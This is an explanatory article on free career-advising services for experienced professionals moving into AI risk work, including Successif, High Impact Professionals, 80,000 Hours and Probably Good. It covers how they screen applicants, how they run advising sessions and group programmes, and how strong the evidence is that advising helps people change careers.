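# Career advising and placement services for experienced professionals moving into AI risk work

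## How applicants are screened

A few non-profits give free career advice to experienced professionals who want to move into AI risk work, meaning paid work to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They usually have to choose among applicants, because each hour with an adviser is expensive to provide. In a 2023 post, Successif, a non-profit that advises mid-career and senior professionals, asked members of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways of doing the most good, to send it candidates who met four conditions: having five or more years of professional experience, being "competent and promising", being "proto-aligned", and having a "proto-understanding" of existential risks.

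Years of experience are the only requirement that a CV can settle. They can come from any profession, and seniority doesn't matter, so a nurse with six years of experience meets this requirement and a gifted analyst with three does not. "Competent and promising" means that the applicant has done their job well and would do well in a field where they have never worked. Successif gave no test for either. "Proto-aligned" seems to mean starting to agree with Successif's own aims, which in 2023 came down to using evidence and reason to find work that does a great deal of good. The term does not refer to aligning AI systems. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and a proto-understanding of them is probably about what someone learns from one serious book or a short course.

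Those were instructions for people making referrals, and Successif may have chosen participants on other grounds. It had not settled its method, since it asked readers in the same post how it could "better screen participants".

In October 2023, Successif also began to screen for interest in AI. It reserved one-to-one advising mainly for people in its new AI programme, with some exceptions, and warned that it might refer others elsewhere. The programme was for professionals who already knew they wanted to work on AI risk. Before that, applicants could arrive undecided and choose a cause during the advising. Of the 102 former advisees in the 2023 post, only 38 had named AI safety as an interest when they applied, while 44 had named global health and development (applicants could name several interests).

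### Successif's scorecard

By February 2026 the procedure was more formal. Successif's *Application Scorer* advertises a part-time contractor job at 30 dollars an hour. The scorer reads each incoming application and uses a structured scorecard to mark it on several dimensions, which carry different weights. They add a short written note if an application fits the scorecard badly or contains a dealbreaker, presumably something that rules an applicant out whatever the marks. They also discuss borderline applicants with the team in writing and recommend an advising track for each candidate. The advertisement does not specify who makes the final decision.

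The scorer's work takes two to three hours a week and does not require expertise. Someone who has taken a course in AI safety or read about it can apply if they can quickly judge whether a person's background and motivation make a credible fit. Successif also wants a scorer who can assess "potential, not just credentials", and gives shortlisted candidates a work test.

The advertisement did not give the weights or name the dimensions, dealbreakers or tracks, and Successif does not appear to have published any of these since. *Successif*, an encyclopaedia entry on the movement's forum last edited in October 2024, lists "concierge services to senior professionals" separately from one-on-one mentoring, so seniority may decide the track, but that is a guess. Keeping the weights private makes sense, because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to them. Successif had a similar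 worry in 2023, when it held back part of its job-market research to avoid helping people with no interest in impact win the same jobs.

The weights matter a lot. Suppose a service scores a school principal and a machine-learning engineer from 1 to 5 on three dimensions and admits anyone with a weighted total of at least 3.5.

| Invented dimension | Principal | Engineer | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
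| Management experience | 5 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Technical knowledge of AI | 1 | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Commitment to reducing AI risk | 4 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| **Total under weights A** | **3.9** | **2.9** | | |
| **Total under weights B** | **2.7** | **3.8** | | |

Under weights A the principal's total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.9, and the service admits the principal and refuses the engineer. Under weights B it admits the engineer and refuses the principal, although their marks are the same. If the weight on commitment stays at 30%, the order flips once the weight on technical knowledge passes about 34%, which is not an extreme weight.

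Successif's 2025 article *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* describes a school principal with project-management experience who received a job offer from an AI governance think-tank as a research manager. Other advisees, including machine-learning engineers, kept the same occupation and moved to an organisation that works on AI risk. A scorecard that relied heavily on technical knowledge could have excluded the principal.

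Successif counts consistency between scorers, or inter-rater reliability, as a mark of success in the job. Checking it means having two people score the same applications without conferring and counting how often they agree. The raw count overstates their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. If each scorer admits 80 of 100 applicants at random, they will agree on about 68 (64 joint admissions and 4 joint refusals). If they actually agree on 84, they have covered 16 of the 32 points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. The advertisement gives neither a measure nor a target.

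High agreement between scorers is worth having because an applicant's chances should not depend on who reads the form. But it cannot show that the decisions are right. Two scorers who both reward fluent prose will agree with each other, and their agreement does not test the scoring weights, because every scorer applies the same ones.

### Two other ways in

High Impact Professionals, a non-profit that helps experienced people move into work it judges to do unusual good in any cause, runs a six-week group course. *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, its call for the round that began in October 2026, asks for motivated mid-career or senior professionals who are sympathetic to effective altruism, have thought about how to do the most good, and do not already work at a high-impact organisation. It describes these criteria as guidelines and invites people who do not meet them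 to apply anyway. The preference for people outside high-impact organisations makes sense for a course about changing jobs.

High Impact Professionals' original call, *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2023), was for people with at least a few years of work experience who had not yet taken many significant steps towards doing good. The later call has no such condition. Readiness to act has always mattered, because participants start taking outward steps during the six weeks. In 2023 the founders also built part of the course around the obstacles that applicants described in the application form.

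Group programmes have a reason to screen applicants that one-to-one services lack. In *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*, Nina Friedrich (2025), who directs High Impact Professionals, argued that the main danger of admitting weaker people is that the strongest participants leave. She calls this "my theory". Her evidence is that participants' most common comment after the first week is about the high calibre of the others. That fits the theory, but testing it would require comparing drop-out between groups with stricter and looser admission.

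High Impact Professionals also keeps a talent directory, for which it hardly screens applicants. According to an early notice, *Sign Up for the High-Impact Talent Directory*, anyone who identified with effective altruism and wanted a high-impact job could fill in the form, and everyone who did was listed. By the end of 2025, the organisation counted more than 4,500 professionals in the directory. Recruiters filter the entries themselves. Admission to the course still affects how people are listed, because the directory marks the profiles of those who complete it.

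80,000 Hours, the largest of the general career advisers, takes people at any career stage, including students. According to its advising page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, as of September 2026, it looks for people who make social impact a main career goal, think about it analytically, know the basics of its career guide, want to work on the problems it ranks as most pressing (AI risk above all) and could excel in a demanding career. The application form takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, writing as head of the advising team, said the form has only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing, and which careers they are considering.

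80,000 Hours uses software for part of its application review. It built the software's criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 advising calls. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the software's decision matches what a staff member would decide, it may act on that decision with no further human review. It checks such cases periodically, and applicants can email to ask for a second look. The November 2025 version of 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* described the same arrangement but also said "We read every application individually". That sentence was hard to reconcile with the rest of the description, and it was gone by September 2026.

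The safeguard is again a check for agreement, this time between an automated system and the staff. A system that copies staff decisions will also copy their mistakes. 80,000 Hours held its 6,000 calls mostly with people it had accepted, so it can have learned little from those calls about the applicants it turned away.

### Acceptance rates

None of the three services appears to publish an acceptance rate. The closest thing is a pair of columns in 80,000 Hours' review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025.

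| Year | Applications | Advising calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The figure of 14 calls per hundred applications is only a rough guide to the acceptance rate. Some people have more than one call, and 80,000 Hours has begun to offer calls to promising people on its own initiative, which raises the ratio, while accepted applicants who never book a call lower it. But the ratio fell too steeply for these factors to explain, since applications grew more than fourfold between 2021 and 2024 and calls grew by a little over half. 80,000 Hours also raised its bar, which by its own account cut the number of calls by about 20%, and it names staffing as the main limit on growth. Someone it would have advised in 2021 might well have been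 rejected in 2024 with the same application.

High Impact Professionals gives the number of participants in its group course but not the number of applicants. In a 2025 funding request, High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*, it reported that the first four rounds took 143 people. The first nine took 569, so the average round grew from about 36 people in the first four to about 85 in the next five. This may be because many more good people applied or because admission standards fell. The share of participants who had moved into high-impact careers fell from 27% to 17% over the same span, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since the newest participants have had the least time to move. In the request, the organization asked for money for "outreach and vetting" and listed a shortage of high-quality applicants among the most likely causes of failure, which suggests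 that it would rather find better applicants than reject more of them.

### Who may be wrongly refused

An application form can show where someone has worked, for how long, what they have read and how clearly they write, but it is much worse at showing how they will behave over the next year. Successif reports that its most successful advisees are proactive, open about their difficulties and vocal about what they need. One of them talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another set monthly targets for rejections, including five declined applications. A scorer may sense that persistence in a paragraph about motivation, but many people who lack it can write a similar paragraph.

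People who undersell themselves are an obvious group at risk of being screened out. Successif observed in 2023 that women among its advisees often played down their accomplishments in interviews, and there is no reason to expect them to do otherwise on a form. 80,000 Hours warns that gender, race and social background affect how willing people are to mention their achievements, and it encourages people from under-represented backgrounds to apply. This may bring in more applications from people who undersell themselves, but it does not make them describe their achievements less modestly.

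In the case study *Lateral workshop applications*, most of the applications that fell short came from people who had not absorbed the field's priorities. The case study tentatively suggests that people learn these by reading around, which need not take very long. If so, a scorer who marks down unfamiliarity with AI risk may be turning away experienced newcomers over a gap they could soon close. However, doing the reading first is an easy way to show seriousness, and 80,000 Hours finds that it gives more helpful advice to people who have done it.

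Applicants may also be refused for reasons unrelated to them. Whether 80,000 Hours can help sometimes depends on whether an adviser knows of a suitable opening that month. It admits that it makes mistakes, invites people to apply again, and offers an AI adviser that needs no application. *Advisors*, a directory last updated in March 2026, lists more than a dozen other sources of free guidance. These options make a wrong refusal less harmful, but a service would have to track the people it turned away to learn how many wrong refusals it makes.

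### Selection and success rates

Screening also distorts the success rates that a service later reports. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Two hundred are strong candidates, each with a 40% chance of finding AI risk work within a year without help, and the other 800 each have a 5% chance. The service admits 80 of the strong candidates and 20 of the others. If its coaching has no effect, 33 of those 100 people should find such work, compared with 87 of the 900 it refused, or just under 10%. The service could then truthfully report that its advisees succeed more than three times as often as the people it turned down.

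The remark about proactive advisees has the same weakness. Proactive people probably find jobs more often with or without an adviser.

A service with few advisers should still select applicants, so that advisers' hours go where they do most good, and 80,000 Hours says that it looks for the people it can most help. But those people may not be the ones most likely to succeed. If advising raises one group's chances of moving into AI risk work from 70% to 75%, ten places given to that group yield 7.5 moves on average, of which advising caused 0.5. If it raises another group's chances from 10% to 30%, ten places yield only three moves, but advising caused two of them. A service that judges itself by the number of moves will tend to favour the first group, especially if its rubric rewards strong CVs.

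A numerical scorecard makes a fair test of the advising possible. Successif could take the applicants whose totals fall close to its cut-off, admit half of them by lottery, and follow both halves for a year or two. Apart from chance, the two halves would differ only in whether they received advising. None of the three services appears to have published such a comparison. A single round would settle little, because with 50 people in each half, a result of 30% against 20% could easily be luck.

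## What happens in one-to-one advising

Successif matches each advisee with an adviser who suits their needs and background, and the two keep talking throughout the career change, which can take weeks or months. Its descriptions from 2023 and 2025 give a fairly clear idea of the order of sessions, though it does not appear to have published a fixed sequence.

The adviser first needs to know what the advisee can already do. Successif's AI programme included skills assessment sessions for this. The adviser also has to learn what the advisee can't easily change, such as where they live, who depends on them and how much they must earn. Successif found that its early advisees' main fears included taking a pay cut, relocating with a family, and losing autonomy in a more junior job.

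They then settle on a direction and turn it into action items, which the adviser follows up at regular check-ins. Successif attributes many of the difficulties of changing careers to a lack of clear strategy and accountability. *AMA*, a question session that advisers from four organisations held on the effective altruism movement's forum in July 2025, gives examples of possible action items. A software engineer with ten years' experience, who found travel and after-work socialising exhausting, asked whether any meaningful job would suit them. Moneer, an adviser at Successif, suggested using job applications to learn about each employer's remote work and team structure and rule out those that would be unsustainable. Moneer also proposed small steps, including contributing to an open-source project and informally interviewing someone in the field, and asked which low-effort tests the engineer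 could try that week or month.

Once the advisee starts applying, the adviser comments on the application materials and runs mock interviews. Successif can draw on its job-market research for these, which collects the questions that employers ask most often for each role. When women it advised worried that they were underqualified, Successif encouraged them to apply anyway, reasoning that the employer would turn them down if they were. That seems sensible, since someone who doesn't apply saves only a few hours and may miss out on a job.

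Introductions usually make most sense once the adviser knows what the advisee wants. Advisers make some introductions themselves, and Successif's opportunity-matching service connects advisees to training programmes and openings.

In 2023, Successif wrote that it often spent much of its advising time "giving people permission" to do what they already wanted to do, such as leaving a corporate job or contacting someone they admired. It took the idea from Eric Berne's transactional analysis, a branch of psychology which holds that people carry instructions from childhood, such as "don't fail", into adult life. Giving permission is harmless when the step is emailing a stranger, but someone with a mortgage and no job offer may need an adviser who is willing to advise against quitting. Successif also recommends examining beliefs such as "I am too old for a transition" by repeatedly asking why one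 holds them. It finds that these beliefs often have no real evidence behind them, though some people who feel underqualified are in fact underqualified.

Successif says it cannot guarantee a job and will not apply, network or interview on an advisee's behalf. Its advisers don't tell people what to do. They are not trained as therapists, so they refer anyone who needs deeper emotional support to a professional.

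### Two frameworks for choosing a direction

In 2023, Successif based its advice on two frameworks. The first is the ikigai diagram, named after a Japanese word for a reason for living. It has four overlapping circles: what a person loves, what they do well, what someone will pay them for, and what the world needs. The adviser looks for work that fits all four.

Suppose a compliance lawyer at a bank wants to reduce AI risk and is considering retraining as a machine-learning researcher, writing unpaid commentary on AI law, or checking whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. The lawyer wouldn't be good at research for at least some years, and the commentary wouldn't provide an income. The compliance job could meet all four conditions in the diagram if the lawyer still enjoys compliance. An adviser who considered only what the world needs might have recommended research, but the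 diagram also requires pay and enjoyment. It doesn't weight the conditions, however, so it can't settle a choice between a job the lawyer would love and a duller one that would do more good.

The second framework comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who suggested that people build on their aptitudes before aiming for a particular job. He uses "aptitude" to mean a kind of work that someone does, or could learn to do, very well. Signs of an aptitude include good feedback from colleagues, enjoyment, and a sustainable pace of work.

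Successif gave the example of someone who wants to audit AI systems. It might first help them get an auditing job unrelated to existential risk, where they would become a better auditor and a stronger candidate, instead of trying to get them a top AI auditing job right away. The exception is when they could go directly into a job where they would achieve more that would not have happened without them.

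The problem with stepping stones is that they take time. Successif argued later in 2023 that AI risks might materialise soon, and that mid-career professionals were valuable partly because they did not need years of study. A two-year detour is hard to reconcile with that argument. The aptitudes approach is easier to defend for someone who has spent fifteen years developing a skill, because for them it mostly means finding a role that uses that skill. Successif's 2025 article names neither framework, but its advice to build on existing strengths is close to the aptitudes approach.

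### Networking, study and rejection

Successif advises people to put networking ahead of mass applications. Openings in AI risk work can attract hundreds of applicants, and occasionally more than a thousand, so a recommendation from someone who knows the applicant helps a lot. Successif also says that US employers never publicly advertise about half of the jobs they create, but it gives no source, and the figure for AI risk work could be quite different. In *AMA*, somebody asked what percentage of roles organisations fill through applications, and none of the advisers answered.

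The advisee who spoke to about 100 people eventually got a job referral through those conversations. At half an hour each, they would have taken 50 hours, not counting preparation. Successif has seen others succeed after only a few conversations, so 100 is probably towards the high end, but not unheard of. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, Chapman describes starting to move into existential risk work in 2023, at 57, after a career in urban planning and non-profits. By the end of 2024, Chapman had met about 140 people, applied for 21 jobs and spent about 740 hours (more than four months of full-time work) on the whole effort, including courses and conferences.

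These conversations can also help people work out what to look for. In *To the Bat Mobile!! My Mid-Career Transition into AI Safety*, Moneer, the Successif adviser, recalls having dozens of them and skimming hundreds of job posts before identifying which roles matched a non-technical background.

80,000 Hours puts more weight on applying early. One of its advisers told a former project manager in *AMA* that applications are worth making even though most will fail. They can take little effort, they force people to learn about organisations, they give practice at interviews, and any feedback is valuable. But according to another answer in the session, some employers make rejected applicants wait 6 to 12 months before reapplying. I think the two services differ mainly in emphasis, since Successif's advisees also send plenty of applications.

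Successif thinks many newcomers are wrong to believe they must become technical experts before applying anywhere, because the field needs many kinds of skill and technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Its advisers have also seen people study too much because studying feels safer than applying or approaching strangers. They recommend looking up what the target role requires and filling only the real gaps. When someone with more than 15 years in operations asked in *AMA* whether to study a cause or promote existing skills, Moneer replied that meeting people in the field had been more valuable than expertise at first, but that learning the context later proved essential.

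Successif suggests building a portfolio instead of collecting more certificates. It could include work such as an op-ed, a small newsletter, a replication of a research paper, or some freelance work. An employer can inspect these, whereas a certificate mostly shows that someone finished a course. People who can't afford to leave their jobs can build a portfolio too. One questioner in *AMA* wanted to work in strategic foresight, the study of possible futures, but had a mortgage and a family. *AMA* advised practising the methods in the current job and publishing something short, such as a blog post on how the questioner's industry might change.

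Volunteering can serve the same purpose if the offer is specific. One of Successif's advisees volunteered for four organisations, offering experience in leading people and evaluating impact. The commitments were small, ranging from one two-hour workshop for a leadership team to an hour a week for three months. None of the organisations had advertised for help. The advisee found out what each one needed and proposed something to fit. Eventually, an organisation working on AI risk invited the advisee to join its advisory board. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a similar case, in which a former school principal mentored the director of an AI safety organisation every week and then joined its advisory board. The two accounts may describe the same person, so they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

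Advisers also prepare people for rejection, because many give up after a few applications and introductory calls, which is often too early to learn much. Someone with a 5% chance at each application has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. The advisee with monthly rejection targets counted unanswered LinkedIn messages as rejections, and Successif also suggests a celebratory dinner after every tenth rejection. Such targets reward effort, which people control, but they could also reward careless applications, so it helps if an adviser reads the drafts.

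### Shorter advising at 80,000 Hours and Probably Good

80,000 Hours often speaks to people only once. According to its advising page as of late November 2026 (*Talk through what's happening in AI*), an accepted applicant chooses an adviser and has a video call about their situation and next steps. The adviser sometimes stays in touch. A second call is most likely when something has changed, such as when the person has narrowed their options to two or three and can't choose between them.

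On its advising calls, 80,000 Hours offers to explain which roles are hard to fill, give a second opinion on a decision, and make introductions. It made more than 1,500 introductions in the previous year, or around one per call if it held about as many calls as in 2024. It also promises to tell people if it thinks they can do more good where they are. It now focuses on people who could make a big difference soon, which often means people with at least five years of work experience, so its focus is closer to Successif's than it used to be.

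Much of the benefit may come from preparing for the call. In an older description of its advising, 80,000 Hours reported that advisees consistently rated the preparation document among the most valuable parts. The document takes about an hour to fill in, and anyone could answer its questions without an adviser.

Probably Good, a non-profit that gives career advice across many causes, resumed its one-to-one advising in 2025 and had roughly doubled its capacity by that November. *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* invites people at every career stage. In a typical call, the adviser asks about the person's background and goals, works through their main questions and helps them plan next steps, according to Probably Good's *Personal Career Advising*. In *Why you should apply for career advising*, a user who had expected little reports coming away from a call of less than an hour with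 new ideas, contacts and more motivation. The user wrote the account too soon after the call to know whether any of this would last.

The contrast with Successif may be smaller than it sounds. Successif counted over 400 sessions with more than 200 people by July 2025, or about two sessions each. Some of those people had presumably just started, and the count leaves out emails, but many advisees must have had only one or two sessions. A single call is probably enough for someone with one decision to make, while an adviser has more to do during an eight-month job search. However, every extra session takes an hour that could have gone to someone new.

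### Evidence that advising works

Successif bases its advice on patterns its advisers noticed in those sessions. By 2023, it had also interviewed 24 past advisees in depth, and it ran an anonymous survey twice a year. These are reasonable ways to learn what people struggle with, but they provide weak evidence about what works because there was no comparison group. The advisee who had 100 conversations credits them with the job, but an article about successful transitions would leave out anyone who had as many conversations and didn't find a job.

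A commenter on the 2023 post had seen a related problem in management coaching. People often said coaching had helped them a great deal, but it was much harder to show that they had become better managers.

Independent research has the same difficulty. *Does Coaching Work?* (Theeboom, Beersma and van Vianen, 2014) pooled studies of coaching in organisations and found average benefits of between 0.43 and 0.74 standard deviations. The largest was for setting and pursuing goals, which is close to the purpose of action items and check-ins. But several of the outcomes, such as wellbeing and attitudes to work, are usually self-reported, and getting a new job was not among the outcomes.

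*Effectiveness of Job Search Interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined 47 experimental and quasi-experimental evaluations that compared job seekers who received help with a control group who did not. The odds of finding work were 2.67 times as high for those who received help. If 30 in 100 people would have found work without help, about 53 would find it with help; if only 5 would have, about 12 would. Programmes raised employment only when they worked on both skills and motivation, as Successif tries to do. They helped middle-aged people less than younger and older ones, which is discouraging for a service aimed at people in mid-career. The evaluations also measured whether people found any job, which is much easier than finding one in AI risk work.

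A large French experiment gives more reason for caution. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers offered intensive placement help across 235 local labour markets, then randomly chose who in each area got the offer. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. The advantage later faded, and part of it had come at the expense of other job seekers in the same area, especially where jobs were scarce. Advisers who help people compete for posts with a thousand applicants could easily displace other candidates in the same way.

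## Group programmes and self-guided planning

Group programmes can let a small staff serve many more people than one-to-one advising does, because the participants advise one another. High Impact Professionals uses this approach in its free online course, the Impact Accelerator Program.

### The six weeks

Participants spend two to three hours a week working alone and another hour and a half in a group session, according to High Impact Professionals. That makes 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks, plus any calls with other participants. The individual work follows a workbook and consists of reading about how to compare different ways of doing good, writing a personal plan and starting to carry it out.

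For its first round in 2023, High Impact Professionals tentatively planned two weeks on the basic ideas of effective altruism, two on the kinds of impact open to professionals, and two on what was holding participants back. The topics for the October 2026 round are exploring career options, turning the preferred option into an action plan, and beginning to act on it. The list no longer includes the basics of effective altruism, which probably suits participants who joined to change jobs.

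The first group session is mostly introductions. After a short welcome, participants talk in pairs in breakout rooms to get to know each other early. From the second week, the groups hold what High Impact Professionals' *Learnings from running programs for busy people* calls mastermind sessions. One person takes the "hot seat" and describes their biggest obstacle or uncertainty, with enough background for the others to understand it and suggest ideas and possible actions.

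Suppose the bank compliance lawyer from the previous section takes the hot seat and says that no AI company would hire someone who can't code. The group might ask how many compliance job descriptions the lawyer has read, and suggest reading ten and contacting two people who hold such jobs before the next session. None of this takes expertise in AI. But if the lawyer asks which companies have a serious compliance team, a group of a nurse, a marketing manager and a civil engineer may not know. High Impact Professionals matches people to groups carefully, which used to take it two days per round, but it doesn't appear to have published its criteria. Someone interested in AI risk may not be grouped with others who share that interest.

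In a group of eight that spends all of weeks two to six on hot seats, each member gets only about 55 minutes of individual attention, or roughly one advising session. Members also hear seven other people's problems, some of which will resemble their own.

The rest of the networking happens outside the sessions. Each participant writes a slide with a short biography and their goals, which everyone in the round can read. Participants also get a weekly message encouraging them to book a call with someone else in the programme, including people in other groups. High Impact Professionals adds sessions on subjects participants request, such as job-search strategy or advice from recruiters, and offers optional in-person meetings at effective altruism conferences.

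The 2023 examples of first actions were donating to a charity and discussing why, applying to volunteer, and applying for high-impact jobs. Applying for a job tests whether an employer is interested, while donors learn nothing about their career prospects from donating.

### What participants have at the end

By the sixth week, a participant should be able to say how they can do the most good with their career and what they will do next, and should have taken the first steps. They also have a written plan and new contacts. In a funding request written during the third round, High Impact Professionals described two more group sessions after the six weeks, followed by monthly alumni sessions. Staff also ask about progress every six months after the course.

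The mark on participants' talent directory profiles is meant to show employers that these people have taken active steps towards doing more good. It is weak evidence of whether someone can do a particular job. It may not even separate strong participants from weak ones, because only 1.5% of participants dropped out in 2025. If everyone who finishes gets the mark, an employer can learn little from it beyond the fact that High Impact Professionals admitted the person.

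The plan is also only a start, since the whole course would cover around 3% of the 740 hours that Chapman, the former urban planner, spent changing careers.

### Volunteer facilitators

High Impact Professionals' co-founders, Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali, led the first round themselves. Rounds have grown from about 30 people in 2024 to more than 100 in 2026. By 2025 volunteers were running almost all the groups, which is how the organisation delivered all its programmes in 2024 and 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff.

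A round of 104 people needs 13 groups of eight, whose sessions take 19.5 hours a week in total. If staff led them, the sessions would take up roughly 30% of their combined 64 working hours a week, before any preparation. Because volunteers lead the groups instead, staff only have to recruit a facilitator for each extra group and keep in touch with them.

The funding request was for $30,000 to cover staff and software for one round. That is $600 per participant for a round of 50, and it would fall to $300 for a round of 100 if staff costs stayed the same. These figures exclude the volunteers' time. Each facilitator gives at least nine hours per round, and some could presumably have spent those hours on other useful work.

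The workbook and schedule are the same for every group, but how well a hot-seat session works depends heavily on who leads it. A good facilitator stops one talkative member from taking over and makes sure someone with a vague worry leaves with something they can do that week. Friedrich, the director, says the sessions work best with clear facilitation and shared norms. High Impact Professionals doesn't appear to have published how it trains its volunteers, or whether some groups do better than others. Groups would be hard to compare after a single round. About one participant in six has moved into a high-impact career so far, so a group of eight would produce one or two moves on average, and a group with none might just have been unlucky.

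Administration is the other limit on growth. High Impact Professionals' *Claudifying program operations at HIP* (August 2026) reports that one round involves about 350 tasks and that a single drop-out requires changes to 15 internal systems. The staff are handing this work to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and by then 11% of the tasks were mostly automated. For example, Claude drafts emails, and a person checks and sends them. A reader pointed out that automation can move work into reviewing and repairs, and suggested counting the human minutes spent on each round. Friedrich replied that the organisation doesn't measure that, but looks at how much it gets done with the same resources.

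### Designing for busy people

Friedrich wrote *Learnings from running programs for busy people* quickly and without new research, so its lessons are a practitioner's observations. She writes that experienced professionals take part only if each session or reading is worth their time. Since they want different kinds of help, she suggests offering several, such as individual advice, networking and volunteering, and letting people choose.

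Another lesson is to start with steps that people can manage alongside a job. Participants post their successes in a dedicated chat channel, which lets others see that people like them have changed careers. Friedrich also encourages participants to pledge part of their income to charity. She estimates that new pledges account for only about 10% of the organisation's impact, but values them because people can pledge during the course, whereas most job changes come months later.

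Asking participants to take an easy action, such as making a pledge, makes sense as a way to keep them motivated, but it could take the place of a harder one. Someone who makes a pledge in week four may feel that they have done their part and put off applying for jobs. Comparing later job applications by people who did and didn't pledge wouldn't settle whether this happens, because the most committed participants are probably more likely to do both.

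The 1.5% drop-out rate is the best evidence that the design works. High Impact Professionals expected just over 200 participants in 2025, so about three would drop out at that rate. Few free courses for people with full-time jobs keep so many of their participants. But Friedrich credits careful vetting for part of the programme's appeal, and people who get through vetting might well finish a less carefully designed course too. The drop-out rate also doesn't show how many participants change jobs, which is much harder than finishing a course.

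### The Career Impact Track

In 2025, High Impact Professionals launched the Career Impact Track, a self-guided version of the course. Participants work through the workbook on their own, but they get weekly reminders and are matched with an accountability partner. The Track has no weekly group session to organise, so it can take many more people for the same staff time. High Impact Professionals describes it as a "more scalable complement" to the main course.

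The pilot ran alongside a round of the main course. By September 2025 it had led to some giving pledges but no confirmed career transitions. The organisation's report on 2025 gave no transition figure for the Track, and no later result appears to be public.

Zero transitions is weak evidence against the Track, because only a few months had passed and High Impact Professionals didn't say how many people took part. If each participant had a 5% chance of a confirmed move by then, a group of 20 would have no confirmed moves about 36% of the time, and a group of 50 about 8% of the time. The result is consistent with a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that the Track gets people into new jobs.

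The main course and the Track share so much material that comparing them could help show how much the group adds to the workbook. A simple comparison of their results would mislead, though, because High Impact Professionals asks other organisations to refer outstanding candidates directly to the main course, so its participants probably start with better prospects. Motivation mattered in the job-search programmes that Liu, Huang and Wang reviewed, and seven people who will ask about a participant's week are probably more motivating than an automatic reminder.

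People can also use the materials without joining anything. In 2023 the founders hoped that a professional would one day "need only go to our site" to find a suitable path. The organisation released a public version of the workbook in 2025, and Friedrich says that the latest version is free on its website, along with other resources. The workbook is a good first step for someone who misses the course's application deadline or is not accepted, and a friend could serve as the accountability partner.

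### Many causes and many ways to contribute

People who finish the programme do not necessarily enter AI risk work, because the course covers every cause and they may decide that they can do more good in global health or animal welfare. High Impact Professionals names GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship, Malaria Consortium and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars as places where former participants have gone. Only the last, which trains AI safety researchers, focuses on AI risk.

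High Impact Professionals also encourages participants to advise organisations, join boards, donate, or found something new, rather than only look for a job at an existing organisation. Founding something new can include "founding to give", which means starting a company in order to donate much of what it earns.

One commenter on the funding request asked whether the programme was adding to a surplus of people who want high-impact jobs. Friedrich answered that employers still have trouble finding exceptional senior people, and that participants who start organisations create opportunities instead of competing for them. The second point partly answers the worry about displacement that the French experiment raised. A new organisation can add jobs, but it also needs funding, and the net gain is smaller if a donor would otherwise have paid for a post elsewhere.

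*Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track* (Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean, 2026) reported that former participants had founded 15 organisations by May 2026. These covered five areas, including AI safety, but the announcement doesn't give a count for each area. Its breakdown by type adds up to 18 rather than 15, perhaps because it includes three projects that an incubator had accepted but that hadn't started yet. Seven of the 18 were founding-to-give companies.

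These results led High Impact Professionals to add an Entrepreneurship Track to the main course from July 2026. Would-be founders get their own group, led by someone with experience of founding high-impact organisations, and introductions to incubators and advisers. They don't need an idea or a co-founder to apply. When a reader asked how the track differed from existing incubators, the organisation cited the support participants give each other and a structured way of dealing with personal obstacles. Some earlier participants went on to an incubator, so the course can also serve as preparation for one.

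Someone undecided between causes should get more from a course like this than someone already settled on AI risk, who will spend part of the 21 to 27 hours on a question they have already answered. The planning and the company of other participants may still make the course worthwhile for them.

### Successif's workshops and peer group

Successif's group activities focus more narrowly on AI. Its *Join our AI program* listed workshops on how catastrophic and existential risks could come about, ikigai, strategies for changing careers, and women and leadership. Its *Career transition strategies* covers the usual difficulties of entering a new field in mid-career, a multistep process for designing a strategy, and resources specific to AI.

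Other organisations sometimes co-host Successif's workshops. The event page for one session, run with a group called SAIGE, listed 59 people as attending. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches courses on AI safety, co-hosted *Inside Successif*, which was open to anyone considering a move into technical or policy work on AI. Nobody gets much individual attention in a call with 59 people, so these workshops are probably most useful as an introduction and as a way for people to decide whether to apply for advising. Probably Good runs similar workshops across all causes. Its *New workshops on how to have a more impactful career* lists three, all free and interactive, which local groups can request for their members.

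The women's workshops could help with the underselling Successif had noticed among the women it advised. A group is a good place to practise describing one's work, because the others can say when someone is being too modest. The best measure of success would be whether the women who attended later applied for more senior jobs and whether they got them, rather than their satisfaction scores.

Successif also runs a peer support group, and considers peer support particularly important for mid-career and senior people. It argues that being among others with the same goals and difficulties gives people encouragement and a sense of belonging, which makes them more confident and resilient. This is plausible for someone whose colleagues and friends have never heard of AI risk work and may find the idea odd. Members applying to the same few employers can also share information about interviews and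 openings, which a group with mixed interests can't do as well. But they may be competing for the same jobs, and people who all want the same change may be slow to tell one another when to stop trying.

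## Job-market research and the roles people are steered toward

To advise people on careers, Successif continuously researches which jobs exist, how much each could reduce AI risk and what employers expect. It reads the strategy documents of organisations in the field, interviews experts and people who work in AI, and follows legal, political and technical developments.

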